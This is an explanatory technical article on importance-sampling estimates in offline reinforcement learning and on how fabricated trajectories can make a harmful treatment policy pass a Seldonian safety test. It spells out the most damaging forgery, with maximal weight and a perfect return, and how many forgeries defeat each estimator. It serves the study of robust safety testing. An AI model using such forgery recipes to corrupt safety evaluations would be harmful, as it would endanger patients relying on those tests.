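# Importance-sampling estimates from corrupted trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

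## Background: judging a new policy from logged trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and then observes the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually given as the probability of taking each action in each state. In the textbook setting, the agent learns by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses only records of past decisions, often made by people.

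Hospitals hold years of records of what doctors did and how patients fared, and an algorithm can search them for a treatment rule that looks better. Testing the rule on patients could harm them, so researchers first estimate its value from the records. *Smart Imitator* evaluates policies for sepsis and type 2 diabetes in this way, using clinicians' logged decisions. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* does the same for loop diuretics, which make the body shed fluid. The learned policy did better in the retrospective estimate but still needs prospective validation.

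A trajectory $H$ is the record of the states, actions and rewards in one episode, such as one hospital stay. The return $g$ is the sum of the rewards, with later ones optionally discounted, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ produced the log. The evaluation policy $\pi_e$ is the new policy, which may never have run. Their true values $J(\pi_b)$ and $J(\pi_e)$ are the average returns that each would earn over infinitely many episodes.

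### Importance weights and two estimators

The log shows what happened under $\pi_b$, and the question is what would happen under $\pi_e$. Importance sampling bridges the gap by counting each trajectory more heavily if the new policy would have produced it more often, and less heavily if it would have produced it less often. The importance weight is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w(H)=\frac{\Pr(H\mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(H\mid \pi_b)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

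where $T$ is the number of steps. The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each treatment, which nobody knows exactly. But those response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, leaving only the probabilities with which each policy chooses its actions. (In a hospital, where no one writes down the doctors' probabilities, analysts have to estimate $\pi_b$ too.) The method needs one condition: $\pi_b$ must sometimes take every action that $\pi_e$ might take. Otherwise part of the new policy's behaviour never turns up in the log.

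Ordinary importance sampling (IS) and weighted importance sampling (WIS) use the same weights and differ in the divisor:

$$\text{IS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i g_i \qquad\qquad \text{WIS}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

In an invented example, a patient makes two visits, and at each one the doctor may give a drug. The doctors in the log gave it with probability 0.25, and the new policy gives it with probability 0.75. Each dose therefore multiplies the weight by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each visit without a dose multiplies it by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The drug does harm, so the return is 0.8 with no dose, 0.6 with one and 0.4 with two. The doctors' policy has an expected return of 0.7, and the new policy has an expected return of 0.5. Here is a log of five patients.

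| Patient | Doses | Weight $w$ | Return $g$ | $w \times g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.111 | 0.8 | 0.089 |
| 2 | none | 0.111 | 0.8 | 0.089 |
| 3 | none | 0.111 | 0.8 | 0.089 |
| 4 | one | 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 5 | two | 9 | 0.4 | 3.600 |
| Sum | | 10.333 | | 4.467 |

IS gives 4.467/5 = 0.893 and WIS gives 4.467/10.333 = 0.432. The true value is 0.5, so WIS is much closer. Even with uncorrupted data, the IS estimate for the harmful policy is well above the doctors' 0.7.

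This result is due to patient 5, who received two doses. If that patient had received only one, the IS estimate would have been 0.293 and the WIS estimate 0.629. Under the doctors' policy, only one patient in sixteen gets both doses, so 72% of five-patient logs contain no such patient.

### Bias, variance and the length of an episode

Despite that result, IS is unbiased: over many repetitions of the logging, its average is exactly $J(\pi_e)$. The proof is one line, because the probability under $\pi_b$ cancels:

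$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w\,g]=\sum_H \Pr(H\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(H\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(H\mid\pi_b)}\,g(H)=\sum_H \Pr(H\mid\pi_e)\,g(H)=J(\pi_e)$$

In the drug example, the three kinds of patient contribute 0.225 (two doses), 0.225 (one dose) and 0.05 (none), for an average of 0.5. But a single term $w g$ has a variance of about 0.70, while the return of a patient treated under the new policy has a variance of 0.015. IS therefore needs about 47 times as many logged patients as a direct trial to reach the same precision.

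WIS is more stable than IS but biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels from the numerator and denominator, so WIS equals the logged return, whose average is $J(\pi_b)$, the value of the behavior policy rather than the policy being evaluated. The bias fades as the log grows. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $n$ turns the numerator into the IS estimate, which converges to $J(\pi_e)$, and the denominator into the average weight, which converges to 1. WIS is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to $J(\pi_e)$ as $n$ grows. It is also a weighted average of the logged returns, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. IS estimates have no such upper bound and can exceed 1 even though no return does.

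How useful the limit is depends on how much the policies differ. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the estimators on a small grid through which an agent moves for up to 100 steps. In one pairing, the behaviour policy had a value of about 0.90 and the evaluation policy about 0.97. The trajectory that mattered most for the comparison had a probability of $1.4\times10^{-47}$ of appearing in the log. After four million trajectories, the WIS estimate had moved little from 0.90 towards 0.97. In most other pairings WIS did well, typically with a mean squared error several orders of magnitude below that of IS.

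The weights behave this way because they are products. If the largest ratio at a single step is $\rho$, the largest possible weight over $T$ steps is $\rho^T$. In the drug example, $w_{\max}$ is 9 for two visits, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The average weight stays at 1, so small weights on ordinary trajectories must offset the very large ones. A typical patient with twenty visits gets five doses under the doctors' policy and has a weight of 1/59,049. Nearly all of the information about the new policy would come from patients whom the log will almost certainly not contain.

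Thomas's grid shows the same pattern at full scale. Thomas logged 500,000 trajectories with a behaviour policy that picked among four directions at random, and the IS estimate matched the true value of 0.900 to three decimal places. About 70% of the individual terms were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261. Thomas calculated an upper limit of $8.9\times10^{59}$ for one term.

This problem also arises in medical research. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* used WIS to compare a policy for managing low blood pressure during surgery with physicians' decisions, but had to compress the cumulative ratios because long cases made the evaluation unstable.

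### From an estimate to a safety test

Given estimates this noisy, a high one is a poor reason to change anyone's treatment. Thomas's remedy is to compute a lower confidence bound, a number that the true value exceeds with high probability, and to act on that instead. The simplest tool for the job is Hoeffding's inequality. Let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be independent random values between 0 and $b$ with the same mean $\mu$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

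$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}X_i \;-\; b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The square root is the sampling margin $s_m$. For IS the values are the terms $w_i g_i$, which lie between 0 and $w_{\max}$ because no return exceeds 1. With $n$ trajectories the lower bound on $J(\pi_e)$ is therefore

$$L_{\text{IS}}=\text{IS}-w_{\max}\,s_n$$

For the five patients and $\delta=0.05$, $s_5$ is 0.547, so the bound is 0.893 − 9 × 0.547 ≈ −4.03, which is valid but useless. Reducing the subtracted margin to 0.1 would require 12,133 patients, compared with 150 in a direct trial of the new policy. With ten visits per patient instead of two, the number required rises to about 520 billion.

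Hoeffding's inequality is crude because it uses only the average and the range. Thomas also examined inequalities that use the variance or the full distribution of the observed values, and some give far tighter bounds when a few values are huge. Hoeffding's inequality matters here because *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020), the main analysis of corrupted logs, uses it.

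For WIS, the corresponding bound is $L_{\text{WIS}}=\text{WIS}-s_n$, with a range of 1 instead of $w_{\max}$. It is much tighter but has no strict guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent values and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the terms dependent. The estimate is also biased. Ozisik and Thomas still include it because WIS works better in practice and needs less data.

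The bound becomes a decision rule inside a larger procedure. In Thomas's version it runs as follows.

1. Split the log at random, one fifth for training and four fifths for testing.
2. Using the training part alone, search for a candidate policy with a high predicted value and a good chance of passing step 4.
3. Using the test part alone, compute the weights, the estimate and the lower bound $L$ for that one candidate.
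4. If $L\ge J(\pi_b)$, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and leave the old policy in place.

Steps 3 and 4 are the safety test. A policy $\pi_e$ that is worse than $\pi_b$ passes only if $L\ge J(\pi_b)>J(\pi_e)$, which means the lower bound exceeds the policy's true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The procedure assumes $J(\pi_b)$ is known; in practice, the user can supply a cautious upper estimate.

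The data are split because an algorithm that searched for the policy with the highest bound and then tested it on the same data would favour policies that happened to look good in that log. Even testing two bad policies instead of one can double the chance of a false pass, from $\delta$ to $2\delta$. When Thomas tried the version without a split, the error rates were far too high.

The guarantee is that the procedure returns a worse policy with probability at most $\delta$. This does not imply that a policy which has passed is better with probability $1-\delta$. Thomas's counterexample is an algorithm that answers "No Solution Found" with probability $1-\delta$ and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. It satisfies the definition, but every policy it returns may be bad. Users also want good policies to pass often, and wide margins make this less likely.

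*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) generalised this procedure into a framework called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines one or more measures of undesirable behaviour and an acceptable probability for each, and the algorithm may return only solutions that pass a safety test on every measure. A drop in expected return is one possible measure.

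Their medical demonstration adjusted insulin doses in a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes, with low blood sugar as the harm to avoid. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never switched to a dosing policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm that simply chose the policy with the best importance-sampling estimate often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to language-model training, making the release of a fine-tuned model conditional on an upper confidence bound on its harmfulness.

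### Four kinds of corruption

Everything so far assumes that the log contains $n$ independent trajectories, each produced by $\pi_b$ and recorded correctly. Real logs are less reliable. Ozisik and Thomas give the example of a sepsis policy trained on data from doctors' handwritten notes, where records go missing and software misreads the handwriting. Most such errors are accidental, but an analysis that assumes an attacker still covers them, because it gives the worst effect that any error of the same size could have. How size is measured depends on the kind of corruption.

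Ozisik and Thomas let an attacker add $k$ fabricated trajectories to the $n$ clean ones, so the corrupted fraction is $\varepsilon=k/(n+k)$. The attacker knows both policies, the estimator, the confidence bound and the clean data, and wants a worse policy to pass the test. Ozisik and Thomas use α-security to measure how well a test withstands this attack. All the clean trajectories stay in the data, so the fabricated ones can only dilute or outweigh their evidence.

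An attacker who can replace $k$ trajectories has more power than one who can only add them, because replacement also deletes real evidence. Once the attacker has chosen which trajectories to remove, the problem reduces to adding $k$ trajectories to $n-k$ clean ones, but the choice of what to remove can matter a lot. In the five-patient example, adding a forged sixth patient with two doses and a perfect return of 1 raises WIS from 0.43 to 0.70. If the forgery instead replaces patient 5, the only real evidence of what two doses do, WIS rises to 0.95.

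Robust statistics often starts from a milder model, which Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. Each trajectory is bad with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and a bad one comes from an arbitrary other distribution. No adversary inspects the log to choose which trajectories to corrupt. The number of bad trajectories is now random. With 1,500 trajectories and $\varepsilon=0.03$, the average is 45, but anything from about 32 to 58 would be unsurprising. A safeguard designed to handle at most 45 would fail in nearly half of such logs, so the user has to allow for more.

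Finally, an error may change many entries slightly, as a drifting sensor or a rounding rule does. Counting the corrupted trajectories doesn't help here, since $k$ may equal the size of the log. The effect depends on which entries change. If every return is off by at most 0.01, WIS moves by at most 0.01, and IS by at most 0.01 times the average weight. Errors in the action probabilities can do far more damage because they multiply. If a log rounds a behaviour probability of 0.25 down to 0.24, a trajectory that takes that action a hundred times gets a weight about 59 times too large, although no single entry looks wrong.

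## How far fabricated trajectories can move each estimate

Ozisik and Thomas analyze an attacker who adds $k$ trajectories to the log and knows every input to the safety test, including $J(\pi_b)$, the failure probability $\delta$ and the clean log. The attacker can therefore choose the fabricated trajectories based on the clean log.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives its attacker similar knowledge and defends the choice for healthcare, where researchers often publish their models so that others can vet them before deployment. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas was instead concerned that the attack stands in for ordinary data errors, when it is hard to know how much milder those errors are. Ozisik and Thomas argue that in intensive care an analyst has to expect the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name in the notes,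 as well as a slightly wrong height. That is a good reason to plan for large errors, although an accident would rarely produce the most damaging trajectory.

Corruption can lower the estimate of a good policy until a safety test rejects it, or raise the estimate of a bad policy until the test accepts it. Ozisik and Thomas study only the second failure. If the test wrongly rejects a good policy, a hospital using the test keeps its old treatment and misses an improvement, but the safety guarantee still holds because it only limits how often the test accepts a worse policy.

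Lobo and colleagues let their attacker push the estimate in either direction. The attacker makes small changes to a limited share of the recorded steps instead of adding whole trajectories, so it can't invent a patient with a perfect outcome. But when analysts estimate $\pi_b$ from the log, as they often do, a small shift in some recorded states changes the estimated probabilities, and with them the weights of trajectories that the attacker didn't touch. This can't happen in Ozisik and Thomas's model because they take $\pi_b$ as known.

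### α-security and quasi-α-security

Let $D$ be the clean log, $m(D,k)$ the log after an attack $m$ has added $k$ trajectories, and $L$ the lower confidence bound on $J(\pi_e)$. Suppose that $\pi_e$ is worse than $\pi_b$, and that on clean data the test passes such a policy with probability below $\delta$. The test is α-secure if, for every possible attack $m$,

$$\Pr\big(L(m(D,k))\ge J(\pi_b)+\alpha\big)<\delta$$

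The probability is over the random clean log, which the attacker sees before choosing the corruption. The tolerance α is how much a user has to raise the required bound to offset the attack. Say the doctors' policy is worth 0.7 and the test is α-secure with α = 0.1. On a corrupted log, the bound for a worse policy may well reach 0.7, but it reaches 0.8 with probability below $\delta$. A user who requires 0.8 instead of 0.7 therefore has the same protection as on a clean log.

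A smaller α means a more robust test. Every test is α-secure with α = ∞, since no bound reaches infinity, so the useful value is the smallest α for which the test is α-secure. To show that a test is α-secure, it is enough to show that no attack on any log can raise its bound by more than α. The corrupted bound can then reach $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$ only if the clean bound reaches $J(\pi_b)$, which happens with probability below $\delta$.

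This argument needs a test that is safe on clean data. IS with Hoeffding's inequality is safe in this sense as long as the importance weights are bounded. With finitely many states and actions and episodes of limited length, the largest weight, $w_{\max}$, is finite, though it can be enormous. With continuous actions, the user has to choose $\pi_e$ so that the weights stay bounded.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to WIS, because dividing by the sum of the weights makes the terms dependent. In the five-patient example, patient 4 carries 10% of the total weight, but would carry 43% if patient 5 had received one dose instead of two. WIS is also biased, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance from an estimate to its mean, which for WIS differs from $J(\pi_e)$.

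Ozisik and Thomas therefore define a separate property for WIS, which does not require the test to be safe on clean data. A test is quasi-α-secure if, for every attack,

$$\Pr\big(L(m(D,k))\ge J(\pi_b)+\alpha\big)\le \Pr\big(L(D)\ge J(\pi_b)\big)$$

Under quasi-α-security, once the user raises the threshold by α, false passes are no more common on corrupted data than they were on clean data. If a test passes bad policies 20% of the time on clean data, it can do so just as often on corrupted data and still be quasi-α-secure. If the rate on clean data is below $\delta$, quasi-α-security implies α-security.

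An earlier version of the procedure, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), avoided the problem by basing the safety test on unnormalised terms. It used weighted importance sampling (WIS) only to choose the candidate policy, where a mistake can't invalidate the guarantee.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) proves a strict bound for WIS in a simpler setting, where each case involves a single decision. The proof uses an Efron–Stein inequality instead of Hoeffding's inequality, and measures how much the estimate moves when a new, independent draw replaces one data point. The bound requires a known $\pi_b$ and a reward of 1 for exactly one correct action and 0 for the rest. It would also respond differently to an attack, dropping to 0 if one forged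 weight outweighed all the others, because the estimate would then depend almost entirely on one data point and the margin would exceed 1.

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, derived finite-sample guarantees for WIS that depend on how much of the target distribution lies where the probability ratio is large. In the drug example, 56% of patients under the new policy would have the largest weight, 9. Both these guarantees and the earlier results assume clean samples, so forged samples still need a separate analysis.

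### The most damaging forgery

Suppose the attacker adds $k$ copies of a trajectory with weight $w$ and return $g$. The two lower bounds become

$$L_{\text{IS}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_ig_i+k\,w\,g}{n+k}-w_{\max}\,s_{n+k}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_ig_i+k\,w\,g}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i+k\,w}-s_{n+k}$$

For IS, a larger $w$ or $g$ always raises the bound. For WIS, a larger $g$ also raises it, and a larger $w$ helps the attacker if the forgery has a return of 1, because more weight on the highest possible return raises the weighted average. With either estimator, the best forgery therefore has weight $w_{\max}$ and return 1, and the attacker does the most damage by using it for all $k$ forgeries.

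To build this trajectory, the attacker finds the state and action with the largest ratio $\pi_e(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, repeats that pair for the full length of the episode and records the highest possible return. In the drug example, the trajectory describes a patient who received a dose at every visit and recovered fully.

A fabricated patient may be medically impossible. A reviewer asked whether the attacker could invent trajectories outright, and suggested that a model of the environment might pick out those that don't fit the rest. Ozisik and Thomas allow invented trajectories, and reply that the analyst doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, so a forgery can look like a rare but genuine event. Rare events can strongly affect these estimates, as with Patient 5, the only one with two doses. Domain knowledge can expose some forgeries. If every patient with two doses has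 a return of 0.4, as in the example, a return of 1 should make a doctor suspicious. How often this works depends on the domain, so the analysis doesn't rely on it.

### The worst case for ordinary importance sampling

Subtracting the clean bound from the corrupted one gives the rise that the attack causes:

$$\Delta_{\text{IS}}=w_{\max}\,(s_n-s_{n+k})+\frac{k}{n+k}\,(w_{\max}-\text{IS})$$

where IS is the clean estimate. The first part comes from the sampling margin, which shrinks because the test counts forgeries as extra evidence. The second is the shift in the average. The rise is largest when the clean estimate is 0, meaning that every clean trajectory has a return or a weight of 0:

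$$\Delta_{\text{IS}}\;\le\; w_{\max}\left(s_n-s_{n+k}+\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

Ozisik and Thomas use this extreme log because the analyst doesn't know which logs $\pi_b$ could produce. The formula therefore gives a valid α, but it may not be the smallest one.

With 1,500 clean trajectories, $\delta=0.05$ and $w_{\max}=100$, the margin $s_{1500}$ is 0.0316. Adding one fabricated trajectory reduces the margin by about 0.00001 and makes up 1/1,501 of the log, so the bound rises by at most 100 × (0.00001 + 0.00067), or about 0.07. Fifteen forgeries can raise the bound by 1.0, and 49 can raise it by 3.2. Nearly all of the increase comes from the shift in the average, and the narrower margin accounts for only 0.05 of the 3.2.

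The α-security guarantee is empty when α is 1 or more, because no return exceeds 1 and so no policy's value does either. With α = 1, it guarantees only that the bound for a worse policy rarely reaches $J(\pi_b)+1$, which is at least 1. The bound may still reach $J(\pi_b)$, which is enough to pass the test. In practice, the guarantee becomes useless at smaller α. If the doctors' policy has a value of 0.7 and α is 0.4, a user who adds α to the threshold requires a value of at least 1.1, which no policy has.

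One reviewer noted that α ≥ 1 seemed pointless and that the formulas almost always gave such values. Ozisik and Thomas take this to mean that attackers can easily make the worst possible policy look like the best one. But the formulas are upper bounds, so these values show only that the guarantee is empty. Whether an attack can shift the estimate that far depends on the clean log.

Ozisik and Thomas add that their analysis extends to other inequalities, including Bernstein's. The extension needs some care where the margin depends on the observed variance, as in the 2015 safety test. A forged value far larger than all the others raises the average by its size divided by $n$, but at $\delta=0.05$ it widens the variance part of the margin by about 2.7 times as much. A single forgery of maximum size can therefore lower such a bound, so an attacker trying to raise it would need several such forgeries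 or a smaller one.

### The worst case for weighted importance sampling

For WIS, the same subtraction gives

$$\Delta_{\text{WIS}}=s_n-s_{n+k}+\frac{k\,w_{\max}}{W+k\,w_{\max}}\,(1-\text{WIS})$$

where $W$ is the sum of the clean weights and WIS is the clean estimate. The fraction is the forgeries' share of the total weight. The rise is largest when the clean estimate is 0 and $W$ is as small as possible. Ozisik and Thomas put $W=w_{\min}$, which gives

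$$\Delta_{\text{WIS}}\;\le\; s_n-s_{n+k}+\frac{k\,w_{\max}}{w_{\min}+k\,w_{\max}}$$

If $w_{\min}$ is tiny, the fraction is almost 1 for any $k$. The fabricated trajectories then carry almost all the weight and raise the estimate from 0 to almost 1.

This formula is looser than it needs to be. Its derivation gives all but one of the clean trajectories a weight of 0 and the last one a weight of $w_{\min}$. A weight of 0 is possible only if $\pi_e$ never takes some action that appears in the log, and in that case the smallest weight is 0 as well. (The formula is consistent if $w_{\min}$ means the smallest weight above 0.) If $\pi_e$ gives every logged action some probability, each of the $n$ clean weights is at least $w_{\min}$. Their sum is then at least $n\,w_{\min}$, and the limit becomes

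$$\Delta_{\text{WIS}}\;\le\; s_n-s_{n+k}+\frac{k\,w_{\max}}{n\,w_{\min}+k\,w_{\max}}$$

The correction is large for short episodes. In the drug example with two visits, the weights range from 1/9 to 9. With 1,500 clean trajectories and one forgery, the original formula limits the rise in the estimate to 0.99, while the corrected one limits it to 0.05. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows ninefold with each visit, so the corrected limit increases to 0.33 for three visits, 0.81 for four and 0.98 for five. The two formulas give nearly the same limit for long episodes, so the looseness of the original doesn't affect the conclusion that WIS has no useful worst-case guarantee for them.

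The estimators also differ in how close a real log comes to the worst case. The table below uses $n=1{,}500$, $\delta=0.05$, $w_{\max}=100$ and $w_{\min}=0.01$. In the ordinary log, the clean weights average 1 and both clean estimates are 0.6.

| Forgeries $k$ | Share of log | IS, worst log | IS, ordinary log | WIS, original formula | WIS, corrected formula | WIS, ordinary log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
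| 1 | 0.07% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 1.0% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 49 | 3.2% | 3.21 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

On ordinary data, an attack can move IS by almost exactly the worst-case amount, because a clean estimate of 0.6 is negligible next to a weight of 100. For WIS with weights of this size, the worst case is much larger than the actual shift, since 1,500 ordinary trajectories have a total weight of about 1,500 and a single forgery adds only 100. With twenty visits, however, one forged patient with a dose at every visit has a weight of about 3.5 billion. Even if the clean weights add up to 1,500, that patient has more than 99.9999% of the total weight, and WIS rises to almost exactly 1.

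### Why these values do not rank the estimators

When $w_{\max}$ is very large, the formula for IS gives a far higher value than the one for WIS, which never goes much above 1. Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding from this that WIS is safer, because the formulas measure only how far the bound can rise. Whether a bad policy passes also depends on how far the bound has to rise, which in turn depends on the true difference between the policies and on how close the clean bound is to the true value.

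Suppose the doctors' policy is worth 0.7. For the ordinary log in the table, the clean IS bound is 0.6 − 100 × 0.0316, or about −2.56, so it has to rise by about 3.3 before the bad policy passes. That takes 51 forged trajectories. The clean WIS bound is 0.57 and has to rise by only 0.13, so eight are enough, even though WIS has the smaller worst-case rise.

Importance sampling (IS) is not the safer choice in any useful sense, because the wide margin of 3.16 that makes its bound hard to move with fabricated trajectories also causes good policies to be rejected. Even a perfect policy with a clean estimate of 1 would have a bound of about −2.16.

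For IS, the number of forgeries needed barely depends on $w_{\max}$ once $w_{\max}$ is very large. The clean returns then hardly matter, and the attacker only needs the forged part of the average, $k\,w_{\max}/(n+k)$, to exceed the margin $w_{\max}\,s_{n+k}$. The factor $w_{\max}$ cancels, leaving

$$k>\sqrt{\frac{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

With 1,500 clean trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, the smallest such $k$ is 49. IS failed at this same number in both experiments by Ozisik and Thomas, while WIS failed after one forgery. If $w_{\max}$ rises from a million to a billion, the worst-case α rises a thousandfold, but the attacker still needs 49 forgeries.

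Ozisik and Thomas suggest a narrower use for the values. Given one estimator and two candidate policies, a user might prefer to evaluate the policy with the lower worst-case rise. In the drug example, a more cautious policy that gives the drug with probability 0.5 instead of 0.75 doubles the weight with each dose instead of tripling it. Over ten visits, its largest weight is 1,024 instead of 59,049, so the worst-case rise for IS is about 58 times smaller.

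### Attacks on the choice of policy

The formulas take the evaluation policy as given. In the full procedure, an algorithm chooses it using the training part of the log, which an attacker could also corrupt. Ozisik and Thomas left this out of their analysis because the safety test is what keeps a bad policy from being used on patients, though one reviewer found the omission odd. α-security already assumes that the candidate policy is worse than the behaviour policy, so corrupting the training data can make bad candidates more common but does not change the definition.

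Suppose, for example, that one candidate in ten is bad and the test passes 5% of bad candidates. The procedure then returns a worse policy 0.5% of the time. An attacker who makes every candidate bad raises this to 5%, which is still within $\delta$.

But this reasoning requires the choice of candidate to be independent of the clean test data, and the attacker in this model can read those data. On any given log, some bad policies will pass the test by luck. An attacker who can also corrupt the training data could look for such a policy and then forge training trajectories that steer the search towards it. That policy would pass even if the test data contained no forgeries. This is the problem of testing many policies on the same data, which the split was meant to prevent. Raising the threshold by α does not solve it, because α covers only forgeries in the test data.

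The worst-case rise also depends on which policy the search picks. If the attacker corrupts the log before the random split, about one fifth of the forgeries end up in the training part. A search that ranks candidates by WIS, like the one in the 2015 procedure, would then favour policies that make the forged trajectories likely and so give them large weights. A user who calculates $w_{\max}$ for the chosen policy accounts for this, but one who fixed α beforehand for a typical policy may have set it too low.

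## The case for normalising the weights

Most users of importance sampling divide by the sum of the weights because it makes estimates steadier. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tested this on policies that rank items in a list. For long lists, normalising cut the variance of one estimator from 314 to 6.5 and raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0. The gain depends on how extreme the weights are. In some simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), normalising changed little or made the error slightly worse.

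The case for normalising as a protection is that the same division also limits how much damage bad data can do.

### Range and scale

WIS always stays within the range of the logged returns, and as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) points out, this holds even if the weights have no upper limit. The property helps most when the weights are wrong but the returns are right. In the drug example, every real return lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so errors in the recorded action probabilities can't push WIS above 0.8, though they could multiply IS by a million. Normalising also requires no tuning, which Kuzborskij and colleagues count as an advantage because deciding where to truncate large weights is a hard problem without good practical solutions.

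Multiplying every weight by the same constant multiplies IS by that constant but leaves WIS unchanged, because the constant cancels. Statisticians rely on this when they know a target distribution only up to a constant, as *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) explains. Suppose the software that keeps a medical log halves the recorded probability of every patient's first treatment. All the weights then double, and for the five patients in the earlier table, IS rises from 0.893 to 1.787 while WIS stays at 0.432.

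Normalising can also help when an error affects some trajectories more than others, as most errors do. Suppose the doctors' probability of giving the drug is recorded as 0.20 instead of 0.25. Each dose then multiplies the weight by 3.75 instead of 3, and each visit without a dose multiplies it by 0.3125 instead of 0.333. With two visits and unlimited data, IS converges to 0.659 and WIS to 0.480, while the true value is 0.5. The WIS limit is the exact value of a policy that gives the drug with probability 0.80 instead of 0.75. Over twenty visits, the average weight would be about 24 instead of 1, which would inflate IS about 24-fold, while WIS would still converge to the value of the 0.80 policy.

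### Wrong behaviour policies in practice

In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), Spear, Komorowski and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on problems with a single decision per case. They turned classification datasets into decision problems where choosing the right label earns a reward of 1, and flipped a tenth of the rewards to add noise. For seven datasets they also calculated the weights from a slightly wrong behaviour policy, such as one that made mistakes on one more or one fewer label than the policy that produced the log.

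With the correct behaviour policy, IS and WIS had similar errors. With the wrong one, the average absolute error ranged across datasets from 0.29 to 1.64 for IS and from 0.13 to 0.17 for WIS. The highest IS estimate was 20.67, for a reward that can't exceed 1, while no WIS estimate went above 0.92. This is good evidence that normalising limits the effect of errors in the weights, but it doesn't eliminate it. WIS errors were still two to four times as large as with the correct policy, and in most groups of scenarios its bootstrapped confidence intervals contained the true value less than half the time.

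Spear and colleagues propose a variant, Kernel-WIS, which divides each weight by the average weight among cases in similar states instead of the average over the whole log. A bandwidth sets how similar the states have to be. A very wide bandwidth gives WIS, while a very narrow one divides every weight by itself and leaves the plain average of the logged returns, so the method is biased towards the value of the old policy. When given the wrong behaviour policy, Kernel-WIS had a lower average error than WIS on six of the seven datasets. It did worse than WIS in a test with continuous rewards, and it doesn't yet handle sequences of decisions.

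Local averaging might also limit the effect of forgeries, though Spear and colleagues did not test this. If the states fell into separate groups, a forged case could dominate only its own group's average. In a group with 5% of the log, it could raise the estimate by at most 0.05, however large its weight. To raise it much further, the attacker would need forgeries in many groups.

### How normalising compresses an attack

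Forged trajectories are harder to contain than wrong weights because the attacker also chooses the returns. Let $V$ be the clean estimate, and let the clean weights average 1, so that IS and WIS agree. The attacker adds $k$ trajectories with weight $w_{\max}$ and return 1. Let $x=k\,w_{\max}/n$, which is the forged weight as a multiple of the clean weight. If $k$ is small compared with $n$, the estimates become

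$$\text{IS}=\frac{nV+k\,w_{\max}}{n+k}\approx V+x \qquad\qquad \text{WIS}=\frac{nV+k\,w_{\max}}{n+k\,w_{\max}}=V+(1-V)\,\frac{x}{1+x}$$

| $x$ | Forged share of total weight | Rise in IS | Rise in WIS if $V=0.1$ | Rise in WIS if $V=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

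For small $x$ the two estimators behave almost alike. Both rise in proportion to $x$, but WIS rises only $1-V$ times as much as the unnormalised estimator. Normalising therefore reduces the rise least for the worst policies, which are the most important ones for a safety test to reject.

For large $x$ the WIS error stops growing, but only because the estimate has reached the forged return of 1, the highest value any policy can have. This bound on the error does not make WIS robust, because an estimate of 1 gets a bad policy accepted just as surely as an estimate of 1,000.

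Normalising can even make an attack harder to notice. An IS estimate of 1,000 is obviously wrong, whereas a WIS estimate that has risen from 0.5 to 0.75 looks ordinary. An analyst can still detect the attack by checking the average weight, which should be near 1 and rises to about $1+x$ under attack. This check works for short episodes, but in long ones a single rare, genuine trajectory can cause the same jump.

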